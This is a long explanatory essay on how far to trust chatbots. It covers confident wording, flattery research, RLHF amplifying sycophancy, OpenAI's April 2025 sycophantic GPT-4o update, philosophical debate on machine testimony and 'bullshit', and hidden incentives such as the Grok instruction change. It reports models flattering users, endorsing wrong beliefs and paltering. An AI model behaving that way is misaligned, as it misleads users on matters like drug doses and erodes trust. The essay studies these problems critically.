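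In the first experiment, people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths and with three degrees of expressed certainty. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. They responded like the children who preferred to learn from a speaker who said more, although the children couldn't check her claims.

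Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People therefore took hedges seriously when the explanations included them. The overestimates came at least partly from default explanations that did not show which answers were doubtful.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models can answer more questions correctly, but the hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis measured in 2026 show that some are still far less likely than others to decline when they can't. Those rates don't measure how confident the answers sounded. Even so, someone who has learned how far to trust one chatbot's answers can't safely trust another's to the same degree.

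### What hedged wording can do

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 55% chance on the other half, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Suppose also that the stakes are high enough that a user needs an answer at least 90% likely to be right. If every answer sounds equally sure, he can only give each one a 75% chance of being right, so he should act on none of them without checking. If he trusts the confident tone and acts on all of them, he will be wrong one time in four.

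If the model hedges on the less reliable half of its answers, a user can act on the confident ones and check the rest. He is then wrong only one time in 20 when he acts without checking, even though the model's answers are no more accurate than before. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not have this effect, because it appears beside every answer.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, found little sign that hedging puts people off, though Price and Stone's results suggest it does and a company might worry about it. In 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted things like sports scores and deaths from COVID-19, then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people who saw the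 range were more likely to follow the forecast, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

This may still be consistent with the confidence heuristic, because a source that can say how wrong it might be seems to know more than one that gives only a number. People can also use a range to see when their own guess is unreasonable. Vague doubt has neither benefit. If a chatbot adds "I might be wrong" to a dose, the man can't tell whether the true limit could be half of what it said.

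## Flattery and agreement from a source with no stake

Agreement, like a confident tone, can earn a chatbot more trust than it deserves. Suppose the man with the bad back has half convinced himself that eight grams of paracetamol is safe and asks someone to confirm it. If a salesman agreed, he would wonder what the salesman wanted. A chatbot has no visible reason to please him, so he may treat its agreement as an independent second opinion.

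### The ingratiator's problem

Psychologists use the word "ingratiation" for things people do to be liked. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Roos Vonk explains that the motive defines it. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you hope to borrow her car afterwards, but not if you just want to help.

Edward Jones argued in a 1964 book that people usually ingratiate themselves to get something, such as a raise or a loan. Praise works only if it doesn't look like a means to an end, but the people most worth flattering have the most to give, and so the most reason to be suspicious. When an employee praises her boss's judgment, anyone watching can see that she depends on him for her next raise. Skilled flatterers try to hide their motive. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, they agree on important issues but disagree on minor ones, and they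 praise qualities that the other person hopes to have but isn't sure about.

Flattery tends to work on the person who receives it. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation slightly improved ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger effect on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effect varied with the tactic and how transparent it was. Onlookers usually notice ingratiation quickly, but its target is less suspicious. Vonk (2002) attributes this to people's wish to believe good things about themselves. The flatterer and the target both enjoy the exchange, so neither has much reason to examine it closely.

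Onlookers aren't neutral judges either. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who see someone else receive a compliment compare themselves with that person, which can sour their first reaction even when the compliment seems sincere. Still, an onlooker might voice a doubt that the target would rather avoid, and a conversation with a chatbot usually has no onlookers.

Flattery can work even on people who see through it. In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta reported an experiment in which 55 students received an overly flattering advertisement from a shop. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where they did the research, says that people consciously discount such compliments, but some of their favourable first reaction remains. The American Marketing Association adds that this automatic reaction had more influence than the considered one. Medical Economics reports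 that the effect was stronger in students who criticised themselves and weaker in those who practised self-affirmation, which fits Vonk's explanation.

Other research suggests that people stay suspicious of a flatterer even after the motive has gone. Right Attitudes (2020), a blog, describes a study in which flattery made customers trust a sales clerk less, even if the compliment came after the sale. Perhaps customers expect sales clerks to be insincere and don't check whether a particular compliment could benefit the clerk. The two studies also measured different attitudes, and a customer can like a shop without trusting its clerk.

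### Praise from a computer

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested flattery from a source that had nothing to gain. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise did not depend on their performance. They still felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the computer more highly than the neutral group did. Their reactions were similar to those of the group that received sincere praise.

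A mistake about motives can't easily explain this result, because the flattered participants knew that the computer would have praised them whatever they did. They had good reason to ignore the praise. Flattery seems to work partly by making people feel good, and checking the flatterer's interests doesn't prevent that. But each group had only about 14 people, and the published results cover how people felt about themselves and the computer, not whether they believed other things it told them.

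In a partial modern test, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with versions of GPT-4o, some of them instructed to praise the user. Praise raised participants' feeling of dealing with someone real from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, and those who felt this more strongly trusted the chatbot more. But participants were not told that the praise was automatic, so the study did not repeat the most surprising part of Fogg and Nass's experiment.

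### Two ways that agreement raises trust

Agreement can make a source seem benevolent, because someone who takes your side appears to care about you. It can also make a source seem competent. If the man is fairly sure that eight grams is safe, a source that gives the same figure appears to know the subject.

The second inference is sound if the source reached its answer independently. Suppose the man thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a guesser that would agree with him half the time. He asks it five unrelated questions, and on each one he favours an answer that is 80% likely to be right. The chatbot agrees with him every time. An expert would agree with all five answers with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and a guesser with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. He should now be 91% sure that the chatbot is an expert.

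But suppose the alternative to an expert is a sycophant that always agrees. The sycophant would be certain to agree with all five answers, so he should be only 25% sure that the chatbot is an expert. The same five agreements are strong evidence of the chatbot's competence if he worries only about ignorance, but evidence against it if he worries about flattery. A single disagreement would rule out a source that always agrees, so disagreeing on minor points is a good tactic for a flatterer.

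People may also judge a source's impartiality by whether it agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Human flatterers usually want something, even if they don't admit it to themselves. A language model can flatter without wanting anything, because training can make flattering answers more likely when people rate them highly. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user in ways that make the model's answers less accurate, which excludes agreeing with a user who is right.

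*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference among raters can grow into a strong habit in a language model. Developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. In the usual version, the first answer's score minus the second's equals the logarithm of the odds that raters will prefer the first. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

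The mathematics is simple if all the answers that agree with a user's false belief have one score and all the answers that correct it have another. If *d* is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model toward high scores. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so that *d* is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training. Training raises agreement to 23% at β = 1, 41% at β = 5, and 65% at β = 10. If raters instead preferred the agreeing answer only 45% of the time, training at β = 10 would reduce agreement to 3%.

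Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

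Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest, though they have not tested it, that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much raters favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favoured truthful answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a narrower problem. In three sets of human ratings, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

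The datasets differed more when users made false claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collected ratings from people in five countries to study their values, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. We would expect this gap if people are most lenient toward agreement with themselves, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. That seems right for ratings in general, though even a small preference can matter if training amplifies it on questions where the user is wrong.

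A trained model's replies may also depend on its assumptions about the user. *Social Priors* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reported their assumptions about people asking for advice. The more a model assumed that a user wanted emotional support, the more its reply validated that user, with a correlation of 0.62. Changing the model's internal representation of such assumptions also changed how sycophantic it was. This shows that a source can give skewed advice without pursuing any interest of its own, much as a friend might reassure you because she thinks you need it.

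### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

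The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The ratings come from the people who asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The new version did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting a flattering model, although the company does have a commercial interest in users coming back.

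### Advice that takes the user's side

Several experiments on how sycophancy affects people concern personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done, and found that on average they did so 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

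The comparison with people depends on which people the researchers choose. Shaoshuai Meng questioned the use of highly rated online comments and expert responses as a baseline in a letter to *Science* (reported in Simanaitis, 2026). Strangers on a forum for passing judgment may well be blunter than a friend. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used judgments from paid online participants instead.

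They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

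| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

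Cheng and colleagues measured trust in a source's ability separately from trust in its integrity. In the experiment that varied tone and the one with real conflicts, sycophancy raised trust in ability by 6–8% and trust in integrity by 6–9%. Agreement therefore seems to improve judgments of both competence and benevolence. It may affect each judgment separately, but a halo effect could also explain the similar increases if people liked the sycophantic source more and so rated it higher on everything.

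Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who saw a model as more objective were also more affected by its sycophancy. When participants thought a reply came from an AI rather than a person, they trusted it less, but it influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference in trust came from endorsement raising it and how much from criticism lowering it.

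### The penalty for disagreeing

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps with this question because it includes a model with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, one of which told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The table shows its scores on ordinary knowledge questions and on a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

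| Instructions | Ordinary questions, right | Right after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53% | 82% |
| None | 54% | 60% |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

The model answered ordinary questions equally well whatever its instructions, so users could not tell from its general knowledge that it was likely to agree with them. Even without instructions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where 50% would have shown no tendency to agree. When users said they liked a piece of work, its feedback was almost always more positive than when they expressed no opinion.

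Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions of the model. The accuracy-first version was more willing to disagree, and people trusted it less than the version with no instructions, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the version with no instructions, which was already agreeable.

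It isn't clear whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it, because the instructions also changed its tone. The people in the discussions weren't choosing between right and wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that they prefer errors. But a developer who relied on such ratings would have picked one of the less accurate versions.

Other 2026 measurements suggest that a model's sycophancy depends on what it has been told about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers the man's earlier complaints about his back might therefore be more likely to give him the answer he hopes for.

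### When flattery lowers trust

People sometimes trust and rely on a chatbot less when it is sycophantic. In an experiment reported in *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. They gave their own answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and 47 of those 50 relied on it for all three questions. The other half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said, and only 29 relied on it for all three. Their stated trust also fell, while trust among the users of ordinary ChatGPT rose.

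The fall in stated trust was statistically significant only among people who learned the right answers along the way. Of those who didn't, 16 followed the sycophantic version every time, though 15 of them said it was unreliable. They could follow it without trusting it, because following a chatbot that agrees with you just means keeping your own answer. Most sycophancy is harder to spot than the agreement in this study, which Carro notes was highly exaggerated. Some participants blamed the agreement on the prompt they had to use.

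Sun and Wang's experiment gives a better idea of what makes people suspicious. Besides varying the praise, they had some chatbots adopt the user's opinion of self-driving cars and others present both sides. The table shows how authentic each seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

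Agreement made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but made a neutral one seem more authentic, and trust followed the same pattern. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal but start to suspect a strategy when they see several together. The differences are modest and come from one topic, but they fit Jones's account that flattery fails when people recognize it.

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice changed people's judgment equally whether or not its tone was warm, so removing the compliments would not remove the harm and might even remove a useful warning. The man with the bad back might hesitate if a chatbot called his question brilliant and then approved of eight grams a day, but he would have less reason to if it replied in a flat, professional tone that this dose is within the safe range.

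## Whether a language model can give testimony

A man whose friend has flattered him can accuse her of insincerity, because she told him things she didn't believe. It is less clear what he could accuse a chatbot of if it wrongly said that eight grams of paracetamol a day is safe. The chatbot may be telling him so, as a friend would, or it may only be producing a reading, as a thermometer does.

Whether a language model can give testimony affects which checks its user should make. To give testimony is to tell someone that something is so and offer one's word as a reason to believe it. Before relying on a friend's testimony, a person has to judge both her competence and her benevolence, whereas a person using a thermometer needs to know that it is accurate and suits the job but doesn't need to consider benevolence.

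The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes beliefs based on testimony from beliefs based on an instrument's reading. He holds that only a being capable of knowledge can be fully criticized for what it tells us. A thermometer can be inaccurate, but it can't be careless or dishonest. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model is more like a person or a thermometer, partly because they disagree about why anyone should believe testimony.

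### Why believe what someone says

John Locke thought that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. But modern reductionists, as Sperber and colleagues explain, accept that testimony can give a listener knowledge if he has other grounds for accepting it, which must come from perception or inference and not from more testimony. This view is easy to apply to a language model, since the listener needs the same sort of evidence for it as for a person or a thermometer.

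Anti-reductionists think listeners have a right to believe what they hear unless something counts against it. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that God gave people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe one another. More recently, Tyler Burge argued that a listener is entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Tony Coady and others argue that words could never have acquired shared meanings if most statements had been false.

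These arguments apply poorly to chatbots. For Reid, the right to believe a speaker depends on the speaker's disposition to tell the truth, and a language model has only the dispositions its training gives it. The argument about shared meanings concerns the people who made the language. A developer could train a model to write only falsehoods in fluent English, and English words would keep their meanings. Burge's principle fits better, because the sentence about eight grams is intelligible and has the form of a statement of fact. But a user who knows that chatbots make things up already has a reason for doubt, so the principle does little to justify trusting one about a drug dose.

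A model's answers might still gain credibility from the human testimony in its training text. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The text's history supports the model's answers only if the corrections that kept people's statements accurate survive training. The paper predicts that training will preserve general writing patterns better than it preserves who said something, where a claim came from or what counts against it. An answer could therefore be worded like a drug leaflet even if its claims aren't based on one.

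Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman developed a different account, the assurance view, in 2005. Moran points out that if a statement were only evidence, it would be suspect, and worse than a footprint or a photograph, because the speaker chose it for its effect. On his view, a speaker gives her listener more than evidence by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. The man on the train who overhears a pharmacist recommending a cream gets evidence but no assurance, so he can't complain that she let him down if she is wrong. A chatbot's user may be in the same position, even though the chatbot is answering him.

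Jennifer Lackey argued in *Learning from Words* (2008) that learning from testimony depends on whether the statement is reliable. In her best-known example, a schoolteacher rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately, because she thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils learn the truth from someone who doesn't believe it. Lackey thinks that only persons can testify, but her example suggests that a listener could learn from a model that has no beliefs. It also shows that intentions affect reliability, since the pupils would have learned something false if the teacher hadn't cared about following the evidence.

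### The argument that a model cannot testify

The argument against machine testimony has three premises:

1. To give testimony, a source must assert something.
2. Only a source that can be responsible for what it says can assert anything.
3. A language model can't be responsible for what it says.
4. Therefore, a language model can't give testimony.

Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of testimony as telling, though some philosophers use looser definitions. Lackey's definition allows a historian to treat a private diary as testimony, even though the diarist never meant to tell anyone anything. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call machine output "quasi-testimony" when it resembles testimony but lacks some of its features. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes a passage in which they compare a human employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker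 with the same announcement made by a computer. Passengers learn their gate in the same way from both, so Freiman and Miller ask why only one should count as an assertion.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that existing theories of testimony were built around human speakers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, calls this approach of revising old concepts or inventing new ones the "Revisionary Stance". A new name may be convenient, but it doesn't help a listener decide how far to trust a model's answer.

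There are also reasons to think that chatbots assert things in the ordinary sense. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, note that part of a chatbot's function is to inform people, and that users already distinguish its claims from its other output. For example, users don't complain of hallucination when a chatbot writes a short story they asked for. Chatbots also defend their claims when challenged and retract them when shown to be wrong, though imperfectly.

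*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of Premise 2. It argues that a source can assert only if its output has the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement, while one fine-tuned for correctness may meet it. The second requirement is harder to meet. As Williams and Bayne explain it, listeners must keep track of the source's credibility, the source must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the source.

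Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to its record, but nobody would say that the complaints punish it. A chatbot trained on human ratings is similar. Users can track its accuracy, and training can adjust it in response to their judgments, but there is little reason to think that the chatbot has interests that a bad reputation could harm. Its confidence, unlike a person's, is therefore not a commitment it can be punished for.

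Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A parent who asks a toddler what she did today and hears "zoo!" learns where she went, even though the toddler only partly understands the rules of assertion and has no real reputation to lose. They call such cases "proto-assertion" and count chatbots' statements among them. This seems better than drawing a sharp line between speakers and instruments. But it gives the man with the bad back little reassurance, because having something to lose is part of what makes a speaker's word worth trusting, and it is the feature a chatbot most clearly lacks.

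Almotahari defends something close to premise 3 by considering what people owe a chatbot. We owe a friend an apology if we walk away while she is in mid-sentence, but we owe a chatbot nothing if we close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari argues that a speaker who takes her partner's goals into account deserves the same consideration in return, so if we don't owe a chatbot that consideration, it can't be taking our goals into account.

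This shows less than it seems to, because a system could reliably fit its answers to what users need without being the kind of thing anyone can wrong. Almotahari allows that a model might still pass on knowledge, as clocks and some animals' signals do, and denies only that it does so by giving its word. The man with the bad back can accept that and still want to know how reliable the model's answers are.

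Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, the chatbot's answer about eight grams is neither true nor false. Williams and Bayne give a similar example, in which ants happen to trace a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. But the ants' sentence is a coincidence, whereas the chatbot's answer depends on the question and on what people have written about paracetamol. Even if the answer is meaningless in this sense, the man will read it as English and may act on it.

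The argument against machine testimony succeeds if testimony means giving one's word, but not if it means any statement from which a listener can learn.

### Whether the company is the one that testifies

If a chatbot can't vouch for what it says, perhaps the company behind it does. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The request she makes to the shopkeeper is her father's. Williams and Bayne report a similar example from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The fines are the department's own because it has endorsed whatever the system issues.

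A general-purpose chatbot has no such clear sponsor for each sentence. Nobody at the company has read the answer about eight grams, and the company may warn users that the chatbot makes mistakes. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem. A spokesman who reads from a script only passes on someone else's assertion, but a chatbot composes its own sentences. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes assertions about what his employer thinks, and he can be blamed if he gets that wrong. If a chatbot is like this second spokesman, we must again ask whether it can assert anything.

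Courts can hold a company liable for what its chatbot says without deciding whether a language model can give testimony. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong answers to the passenger's questions about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A company can be liable for a statement it didn't make. The maker of a faulty thermometer may have to pay for the harm it causes, but the maker never told a patient that he had no fever. The company behind the plain chatbot is in a similar position when the chatbot gives the wrong dose. The airline's case is closer to real testimony, because the airline put the chatbot on its website to answer on its behalf and had the authority to set its own fares. A listener therefore has more reason to treat a chatbot's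 answer as a company's word when the answer concerns that company's own prices or policies.

Another proposal is that nobody testifies. Fintan Mallory's view, as Williams and Bayne describe it, is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can talk. They object that this treats a chatbot like a calculator, although a chatbot has far more of the abilities that speech requires. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* points out that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. A user who acts on them, for example by swallowing eight grams of paracetamol, faces real consequences.

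### The charge of bullshit

In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lies. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The politician doesn't know or care whether this is true, or whether anyone believes it, as long as he seems sincere. Bullshit can therefore be true. But Frankfurt says the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

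In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination" does. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their distinction between soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, and hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. The three hold that language models produce soft bullshit and may produce hard bullshit, depending on whether we should credit them with intentions.

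Fisher doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't care whether they are greeting anyone, but they aren't bullshitting. She proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind: a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this, but that suitable safeguards can stop them. In October 2023, ChatGPT responded to her prompt with an invented story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident.

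Hicks and his colleagues' account also seems too broad. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, whose objections Wyatt describes, note that on this account every answer a language model gives is bullshit, including a helpful report on the flaws in a draft article. They add that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, likewise argues that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications and analyses language models by their function instead.

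Research on the models' internal activity supports these critics. Williams and Bayne describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024), who found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that differed between true and false statements. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Other researchers urge caution about calling these patterns beliefs, but a source doesn't need beliefs for its output to depend on the truth.

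Artificial Analysis's 2026 test results support the same conclusion. About 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have been able to answer about 93% of the whole test correctly, but even the model with the most right answers got only 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

A process can produce something that tracks the truth without rewarding truth directly. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it produced eyes that let animals see where things are. Defenders of the charge can reply that pre-training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, but this doesn't show that the resulting model fails to track the truth.

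Training can also weaken the connection between what a model estimates to be true and what it asserts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced a Bullshit Index, which equals 1 minus the strength of the correlation between a model's internal estimate that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 1 when the model's claims are unrelated to its estimates. A consistent liar would score near 0, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its estimates. The study found that training on human feedback was associated with greater indifference to truth and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training incentives can produce patterns that look like deception in a system with no intention to deceive.

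How much a model's answers depend on what it has learned varies with its training and the question, so it is too strong to say that language models are inherently indifferent to truth.

Wyatt would avoid the problem by judging only the output. He defines bullshit as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. His example is a waiter who describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". This definition doesn't require a view about machine minds, but it is less useful for judging sources. The kind friend's wrong dose would count as bullshit because it doesn't help the man, even though she was trying to tell him the truth.

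### Indifference and the benevolence check

In people, indifference is a failure of benevolence, as with the man at the bus stop who invents directions. Indifference seems to need its own category only if benevolence means wishing the listener well or having nothing to gain by misleading him.

A language model may have no intentions, but that is no more a reason to distrust it than to distrust a thermometer. For a model, the useful counterpart of benevolence is whether its answers depend on the information it has. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is right half the time. Its internal signal is right 90% of the time, but its answer follows the signal on only half of the questions and is random on the rest, so it is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. A second chatbot always follows its signal, but that signal is right only 70% of the time, so the two chatbots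 are equally accurate.

A user would find the two models equally accurate, but on a simple version of the Bullshit Index the first would score 0.5 and the second would score 0. The first has knowledge that it doesn't pass on, while the second needs more knowledge. This resembles the difference between a failure of benevolence and a failure of competence, and it doesn't require a motive. Indifference can therefore still count as a failure of benevolence, provided that judging benevolence includes checking whether a source passes on what it knows as well as whether it stands to gain.

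A user can't see a chatbot's internal signals, so he can't make this check himself. He can still ask about the motives of the people who trained the chatbot or gave it instructions. People have long judged instruments this way. A customer who suspects a butcher of tampering with his scales has reason to distrust the reading, even though the scales have no intentions. The table shows what each theory of testimony implies for the man with the bad back.

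| Theory | What he needs before believing the chatbot | Where the benevolence check goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Evidence that its answers to such questions are usually right | To the people behind it, since their aims are part of the evidence |
| Default right to believe | No strong reason for doubt | To the people behind it, since their aims could be a reason for doubt |
| Assurance | Someone who vouches for the answer | To whoever vouches, if anyone does |
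| Reliability of the statement | A reliable answer and some reason to think it reliable | To anyone who could make the answers less reliable |

On each theory, he should judge the chatbot's competence and other people's benevolence. Those people may mean well and the dose may still be wrong, so he should check the answer even if he has a good opinion of the company.

He might also ask the chatbot whether anyone has paid to influence it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, explains why the answer may be poor evidence. On her account, a model's statement about itself is evidence of something only if it refers to that thing and was partly caused by it. She traced models' usual denial that they are conscious and found that it was almost absent from the large body of text they first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. The denial therefore seems to come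 from those dialogues. A chatbot's claim to have no commercial interests could have a similar origin, and the chatbot might make it whether or not it had a sponsor.

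## Incentives the audience cannot see

A chatbot might deny having a sponsor when it has one, and a man asking it about his bad back would have no easy way to find out. An audience can miss a stake in three ways. The source may conceal it, like a doctor who recommends a drug without mentioning that its maker pays her. The stake may belong to someone whose claims the source repeats, as when a pharmacist sincerely repeats what a manufacturer wrote in a leaflet. Or the stake may have shaped the source's training without being the source's own goal. A doctor who learned about pain on courses that manufacturers paid for may favour their drugs for years, although she gains nothing by it.

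A chatbot's answers can serve interests that its users cannot see. An operator can tell it to promote a product and keep quiet about it. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer directs people who ask ChatGPT for news toward the publisher's outlets, which could bias users without their realizing it. The paper adds that a model may unintentionally steer people toward products that its training data covers disproportionately. If manufacturers wrote much of that text to sell their products, their commercial interest has shaped the model, even though the model has no goal of selling anything. Training can also make a model sycophantic without anyone wanting flattery.

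Hidden incentives leave different evidence depending on where they come from. Deliberate concealment usually involves a payment or an instruction, which somebody could leak. The interests of an owner or partner may be public, even if the audience doesn't think of them. But if training skewed a chatbot's answers, there may be no instruction to find, and the people running it can honestly deny having given one.

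### An owner's influence on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its policies, and promised to publish the instructions and stop employees from changing them without review.

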